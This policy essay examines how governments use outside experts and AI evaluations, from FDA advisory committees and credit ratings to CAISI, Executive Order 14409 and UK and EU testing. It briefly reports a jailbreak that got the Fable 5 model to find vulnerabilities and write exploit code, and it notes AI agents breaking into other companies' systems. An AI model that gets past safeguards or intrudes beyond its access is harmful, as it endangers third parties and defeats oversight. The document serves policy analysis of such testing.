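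Chile put its budget rule into law in 2006. Each year one panel of experts estimates how far the economy is from its trend, and another estimates the long-run price of copper. In a slump, temporary revenue is negative, so the government may run a larger deficit.

Suppose the government collects $50 billion and spends $46 billion. If the panels' estimates imply that $6 billion of the revenue is temporary, the apparent surplus of $4 billion is a structural deficit of $2 billion. If the target is a structural balance of zero, the government has to cut spending or raise taxes by $2 billion. A ministry that made the estimates itself might decide that only $2 billion was temporary and conclude that it could spend $2 billion more.

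Frankel reports that Chile's forecasts one year ahead were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4 percent of GDP for the budget. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and about 70 percent of that period came before the panels. The government's saving is more persuasive evidence for the panels. When copper prices rose after 2003, it saved most of the windfall, although its popularity fell very low as demands to spend the money grew. It therefore had money to respond when recession came in 2009. Frankel gives individual leaders part of the credit, and one country's experience isn't enough to determine how much the panels contributed.

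In 2013 the EU passed a broader rule requiring euro-area governments to base their draft budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Endorsement is the weaker safeguard. If growth between 1 and 2 percent is plausible, a ministry can choose 1.9 percent every year and still win approval.

An independent body also needs some way to make a government act on its objections. In October 2018 Italy's parliamentary budget office refused to endorse the government's forecast of 1.5 percent growth for 2019. The government submitted its budget anyway, and lowered the forecast to 1 percent only in December, during a dispute with the European Commission. Actual growth was well below both forecasts.

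Later studies mostly support independent forecasting. In 2013 Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro countries where an independent institution supplied budget forecasts. In a 2018 study for the International Monetary Fund, Roel Beetsma and colleagues found that countries with independent fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Both results are correlations, and governments that already intend to be careful are probably more willing to create such bodies.

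Politicians can also comply with the duty to use outside forecasts and still get the answer they want. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, has to assume that current law will stay in force. Frankel notes that legislators have given tax cuts expiry dates while publicly promising to extend the cuts, so the office had to predict a small loss of revenue.

### Advice that the FDA may refuse

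The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In difficult cases it can convene an advisory committee, a panel of mostly outside medical and scientific experts. The members discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the FDA can overrule them.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88 percent. For new drugs, the pattern of disagreement depended on how long they waited before checking:

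| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a vote in favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a vote against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The November 2022 figures leave out eight votes that a committee later repeated. Many of the drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote were approved years later, and new evidence may have appeared by then. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found a higher rate of disagreement, 22 percent of 376 voting meetings between 2008 and 2015, and the FDA was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. That study followed each decision for only a year, so it would have counted any later approval as a refusal.

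High agreement doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that members may predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also cites supportive votes in public statements, which can be symbolic use. There is some evidence that the meetings themselves are valuable, though. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used meeting transcripts to model how members learn from one another, and estimated that deliberation makes decisions significantly more accurate.

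The more serious weakness is that the FDA largely chooses when to consult a committee, and a high rate of agreement means less when it rarely does. By law, it must either refer a new drug to a committee before approving it or give written reasons for not doing so, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Writing the reasons is much less work than holding a public meeting. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021, as Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*.

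An agency that overrules its advisory committee can face a backlash. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after 10 of 11 committee members had voted against it. Several members resigned, and one called it possibly the worst approval decision he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Such a reaction may make the agency less willing to ignore advice, but also less willing to seek it.

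Committee meetings have since become rarer. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the FDA went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024. With only seven votes, three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time even if the underlying rate were still 16 percent. The fall in the number of meetings is clearer. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said he was considering ending committee meetings on individual drugs, which he called unnecessary and a lot of work. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that nine months passed without a committee meeting on a drug application before one met on April 30, 2026.

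Outside advice can also be less rigorous than the agency's own. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, calls the vote a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest the week before, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide effort to recruit committee members. How the agency chooses among the candidates will partly determine whether the committees become more useful.

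### Credit ratings in bank regulation

Delegation goes further than advice, because the outsider's judgement takes effect unless the agency steps in. US financial regulators delegated in this way to credit rating agencies, private companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936 the regulator of national banks barred those banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in recognised rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote ratings into its capital requirements for brokers, which set how much of its owners' money a firm must have available to absorb losses.

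In 2001 bank regulators extended this approach to securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans. The basic calculation was:

required capital = amount invested × risk weight × 8%

The risk weight was 20 percent for securities with the top grades (AAA and AA), 100 percent for BBB, and 200 percent for BB. A bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of AAA securities, and $16 million if the same securities were rated BB.

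Relying on ratings saved regulators a great deal of work, since they could not have studied every security themselves. But it also made a high rating valuable even if investors learned nothing from it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that the rating agencies were partly selling "regulatory licences", or access to lighter treatment under the rules. The company issuing a security also chose and paid the agency that rated it, so an issuer that expected a low grade from one agency could go to another.

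The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better, so payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, and a few large banks brought the rating agencies much of this business. Those banks could also redesign a security until it just qualified for the grade they wanted. The conflict of interest seems to have done the most damage where ratings were hardest for outsiders to check.

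In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave every federal agency a year to review its rules for reliance on credit ratings. Agencies then had to remove those references and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Finding substitutes took longer, and bank regulators did not adopt their main replacement for ratings of mortgage and similar securities until 2013. It is a formula that uses factors such as how many of the underlying loans are in arrears and how much loss other investors would absorb first. Banks that buy ordinary bonds now have to judge for themselves whether the issuer can repay. These methods may be no more accurate than ratings, and small banks may struggle to apply them, but a bank can no longer satisfy the rules just by citing a rating.

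### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. Through Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that Congress mandated, it lets manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency would need far more staff to do all the certification work itself. Delegation also coexisted for years with what the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General calls an excellent safety record.

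The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made it do so repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. US regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

According to the inspector general's 2021 audit, Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but gaps in the FAA's guidance and procedures led the agency to significantly misunderstand MCAS (Centre for Aviation, *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes*, 2021). Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House transportation committee, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe".

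The audit also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were independent enough of the company (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). Boeing paid these employees and influenced their careers. Business Jet Traveler describes a case from the House investigation in which one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

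More FAA engineers would not have been enough, because in some cases the agency had the knowledge it needed and did not act on it. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), a House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that report, which the committee presented in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). But the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also investigated, and its staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether the grounded aircraft could fly again, when Boeing and the FAA were both under intense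 scrutiny.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. Manufacturers must also disclose more safety-critical information. Before the FAA delegates work on certain critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

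A change in the law doesn't give an agency the staff to enforce it. Two months after the change, the inspector general still found weak oversight of Boeing's delegated employees and limited engineering resources at the FAA, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but thought retaliation was still possible, especially through decisions about pay and furloughs.

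### Who pays, who checks and who has to explain

Reliance on outsiders goes too far when the agency can no longer tell that they are wrong, or can tell but has no practical way to reject their advice. The risk depends partly on who pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

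For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The problem they addressed arises wherever a party chooses its own examiner, including under state laws on AI audits.

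The repeated measurements may have mattered as much as the money. Suppose that an auditor gains G by giving a client a false pass and loses F if the agency finds out. The agency repeats a share q of the audits, and its staff spot a false result with probability d. Honesty then pays when:

q × d × F > G

Suppose a false audit result brings a gain (G) of $1,000 and, if caught, a penalty (F) of $20,000. If staff always spot a false result when they check, checking just over 5 percent of audits is enough to deter cheating. If they spot only 1 in 25, even checking every audit would not deter it, because the expected penalty would be $800. An agency can therefore delegate most of the work and check a sample, as long as it keeps people who can recognise a bad result. If the agency is unwilling to impose the penalty, F is effectively small, which weakens deterrence just as missing the error does.

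A duty to give reasons addresses the opposite danger, that an agency will ignore good advice because it is unwelcome. The British government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 to make its official forecasts. Ministers may reject these forecasts but must tell Parliament why, so they keep the final decision and everyone can see when they depart from the advice.

In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, got around this arrangement by announcing about £45 billion a year in tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. The price of government debt fell sharply, partly because of how pension funds had invested, and he lost his job three weeks later. Under a law passed in 2024, the Treasury must ask for the office's assessment before it announces very large tax or spending measures. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the office must produce one anyway. The FDA's advisory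 committees, by contrast, can't meet unless they are asked to.

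## How has the US federal government used AI evaluations?

US policy has mostly relied on companies agreeing to AI testing, rather than on legal duties like those in British and Chilean budgeting. Federal officials can use tests run by government staff, by developers on their own systems, and by third parties. In June 2026 a third party's findings led the government to restrict a new AI model within days. But much of the government's own testing is no longer public, so outsiders can seldom tell how officials use the results.

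### CAISI since 2023

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, in 2023 under President Biden. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

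President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025, but his administration kept the institute and renamed it that June. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

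Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that, under the new agreements, developers may give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. When a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn that its safeguards worked on that request, but they also need to know what the model could do if someone got past those safeguards.

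CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but its budget is small and its leadership has changed repeatedly. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April 2026 its director lost his job within days of being hired. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's order for officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

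CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the data. An agency without private access to CAISI now can't even receive the reports, which is the lowest rung on Knott and Wildavsky's ladder.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Some think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Such support can matter, as the intelligence agencies' prediction market closed because no office would take responsibility for it. But critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry,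 although the AP article gives no example of this.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
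2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination in the first step and must consult several other officials. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may get it later. Companies don't have to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

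Government testers therefore do all the testing the order describes. Developers supply the models, and officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order assigns no role to third-party evaluators. It also does not mention CAISI, though it lists the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among the officials to consult.

A reasonable argument for putting the NSA in charge is that few civilian agencies know as much about cyberattacks, and an agency needs expertise to judge whether a test resembles a real attack. This argument is weaker for other dangers. A threshold based only on cyber capabilities would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

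### Did Claude Mythos Preview open the window?

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had shown selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The timing suggests Mythos helped bring about the order. In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for AI testing, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block them. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with the government on the order's approach from about the third week of April.

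These events broadly fit Kingdon's model, in which a problem, a proposal and political support have to come together. Mythos made the problem urgent, and CAISI's agreements had already shown that companies would accept voluntary testing. Political support was the least secure of the three. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. He reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed 12 days later was scaled back, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

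The order's focus on cyber capabilities also suggests that Mythos helped prompt it, because Biden's order had dealt with AI safety more broadly. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the administration already wanted more testing. Its 2025 AI Action Plan had recommended building an "evaluations ecosystem". It is also unclear whose tests persuaded officials. Anthropic, which developed Mythos, had itself warned of the damage the model could do in the wrong hands, and this warning may have influenced officials more than any independent evaluation.

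### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A week after Trump signed the order, and well before the new process was ready, officials faced a decision about a particular model. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its next Mythos system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 had the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards and was available to anyone.

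Government testers, third parties and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total examining Fable's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

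Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. When the company ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Officials can't tell how much danger a model adds until they know what attackers could do without it. The National Hurricane Center similarly measures forecasts against a simple baseline. Anthropic had an interest in the answer, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the reported capabilities as already available in existing models.

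The administration blamed Anthropic's behaviour as well as the flaw. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. On June 26 the government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

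This is the clearest documented case of instrumental use, in which an AI evaluation changed a federal decision. The evaluation that started it came from Amazon rather than the government or the developer. However, Amazon is not a specialist evaluator such as METR, and it is one of Anthropic's partners in the Mythos programme.

CAISI's influence is harder to establish. Its tests preceded the decision to lift the controls, but so did two weeks of negotiation, a new classifier, and Anthropic's preparations to offer the government more access to future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. CAISI also belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so its tests hardly count as outside evaluations.

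A narrow finding in the Amazon report seems to have had more effect than thousands of hours of earlier testing, perhaps because the earlier tests showed that Fable's safeguards were better than those of previous models, a result that did not call for any particular action. The Amazon report described a specific failure, and export-control law let the Commerce Department act on it immediately.

The episode does not amount to adoption because it left no published rule about how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have started to draft a common scale that would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Commerce used such a scale every time, it would have a routine. Former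 Commerce official Christopher Padilla calls the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### An unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the administration had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, which stay under the developer's control, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials from several offices would take part.

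Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant, because testers examine nearly the same system that customers will use. It also leaves developers less time to fix any problems the testers find.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copies, so testing it before release would be especially valuable. But a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over the Chinese companies that make some of the most advanced open models, so including open models might burden American companies more than their Chinese competitors.

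The White House official defended the decision by telling Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified. There are better arguments for secrecy. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worried the agency most. Companies also need to trust the government with models they have not yet released. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

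These arguments justify hiding the tests and the models, but are much weaker reasons to hide the procedure, such as which models qualify and who reviews them. Even the companies at the early-August briefing could not photograph or scan the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so they have partly had to rely on memory. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the decision not to publish was "baffling".

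Concentrated authority is another problem. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She suggests adding outside assessors. The Hurricane Center also judges its own forecasts, but anyone can compare its published figures with where the storms went, while nobody outside the government can do the same with a classified threshold.

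Some critics also doubt that the framework is really voluntary. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called it "de facto licensing". The Fable controls make that description more plausible, because they showed companies that the government could take a model off the market with a few hours' notice or less. BGR, however, considers a voluntary framework a workable starting point. One advantage is that the government could begin reviews without waiting for Congress.

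### Testing before agencies use AI

Federal agencies also buy AI systems for their own staff. They already have to choose among products, so they could use evaluations as part of that process, much as American cities improved a sentence in letters they were already sending.

In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them. The agreement supports USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try different models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in "real federal workflows". The two organisations also plan checklists that other agencies can adopt.

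Testing AI in real workflows could reveal problems that a simple benchmark misses. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only whether it booked the right flight, they may not notice a serious mistake it made along the way.

GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Such a broad right could give officials useful information that a supplier would prefer to keep private. It could also let them reject a product for political reasons and describe the decision as technical. GSA did not tell FedScoop what standards it would use or whether it would publish the results, so it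 is too early to tell which use will be more common.

A contract dispute has so far affected purchasing more visibly than any test of AI capabilities. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and the dispute led to a government-wide ban. The FedScoop report identifies no purchase that a CAISI evaluation changed.

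In July NIST announced another possible source of evidence, a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will use private data to grade how well models perform in selected areas. Keeping the data private should make it harder for developers to train models on the answers. The grades' effect on purchases will depend on whether agencies make them part of their procurement procedures.

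### The White House Accord

The administration turned to auditors chosen by the companies after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page agreement with four layers:

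- Internal controls monitor models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

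On December 3 members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which Reuters took from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance |

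Unlike the June order, the Accord gives third parties a role, but that role is auditing, and an auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works without measuring how capable its models are. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no duty to send them to an agency. If companies don't share the reports, the audits can't inform federal decisions.

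The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Accord calls for independence, but as described it does not include random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund or repeat inspections. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if companies are encouraged to use their own teams and outside evaluators.

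Self-policing has some advantages. Developers can examine a model throughout training, long before any 30-day government review, and six companies can agree to a page of commitments faster than Congress can pass a law. The Accord also leaves open turning its terms into law "over time". For now, the Accord itself imposes no legal penalty on a company that misses a deadline, though the company risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

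### Do official documents cite outside evaluators?

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the Congressional Research Service's explanation of it mentions METR or Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Neither document cites an outside forecast of AI capabilities. This is weak evidence that officials ignore such work, because both documents are short and executive orders rarely list their sources. Other agencies may cite METR or Epoch AI, and the NSA may rely on outside research in assessments the public can't read. An official can also learn from a report without citing it, as one at the British Home Office did.

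The order's process also does not formally include forecasts. Its tests measure what a model can do shortly before release, which helps officials decide how to handle that model. But an agency that needs two years to hire specialists or replace vulnerable software has to estimate what later models will do.

Two reports could provide better evidence of whether outside work reaches senior officials. Trump has asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities.

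Congress may also create legal duties. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised more oversight of AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

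## How have Britain, the European Union and US states used AI evaluations?

Britain employs its own testers but has to ask developers for access. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand evidence, run its own tests and impose fines. Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor every year, while California and New York rely mostly on disclosure.

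Nearly all the legal duties in these systems fall on companies. A law can require a developer to test a model and send the results to an agency without requiring the agency to do anything with them. Examining the agency's duties separately helps show whether an evaluation is likely to affect a government decision.

### UK AISI's staff and budget

UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who now chairs the institute. In September 2023, Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, his department had only one full-time researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced models). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

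Britain's AI Security Institute hired senior people from the companies whose models it would test. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had led teams between them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An early page on the institute's website listed just over 30 technical staff. The institute now lists more than 100, along with funding of £66 million a year and priority access to government computing.

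These staff can run difficult tests and judge tests run by others. The National Hurricane Center used this kind of absorptive capacity to assess Google DeepMind's model. However, testers recruited from the same few developers may share those companies' assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for.

### Access by agreement

Developers give UK AISI access to their models under voluntary agreements and decide for themselves what to do about the results. The institute is not a regulator, and it has no power to compel a company to hand over a model or to block a release.

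In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not given the institute the pre-release access that the British government thought they had promised. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can still withdraw their cooperation, so the institute has some reason to avoid antagonising them. But a company that shut out government testers would also face awkward questions.

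The institute has worked with outside evaluators from the start. In September 2023 the taskforce named ARC Evals, which later became METR, as one of its partners. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations, and METR later moved its tests to Inspect. Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test, much as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's standard format made forecasts easier to compare.

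UK AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project had raised £27 million by February 2026 and was supporting 60 projects. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, so these grants pay for better methods and safeguards more than for tests of particular models.

### Who acts on UK AISI's findings?

The institute is unusually close to senior officials. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* listed Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director in early 2026. Test results can therefore reach the prime minister's office and the security services through few intermediaries. SAGE had similarly direct access to ministers in September 2020, when the government declined its advice on a lockdown.

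UK AISI's clearest documented effects are on developers. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards from the institute and had fixed some of them. The same month, the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice for developers on inviting outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards. The advice draws on the institute's testing experience but doesn't commit any ministry to a decision.

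The institute's effect on ministries is harder to trace. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. A health or defence official could learn a lot from the report without citing it, which would be conceptual use. No law requires officials to read the report or respond to it, whereas ministers who reject an economic forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility must tell Parliament why.

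### What the EU requires of external evaluators

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced ones must evaluate and address their models' risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over a model. The tests must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act does not specify whether the testers should come from inside or outside the company.

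A code of practice fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has to meet the Act's requirements and show its compliance in some other way.

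Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the access these evaluators should get. This includes the model's written reasoning, the numbers it computes internally, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

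A developer may do without external evaluators in two cases:

- The model counts as "similarly safe" to one whose compliance is already established.
- The developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed.

The first exemption saves developers from repeating a full evaluation after every minor update. But it depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, according to another encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Two models with the same scores can differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure, including how they behave when working alone for hours. The second exemption is hard to avoid while there are so few qualified evaluators. It may apply most often in specialised fields such as biological weapons, where an outside check would be especially valuable.

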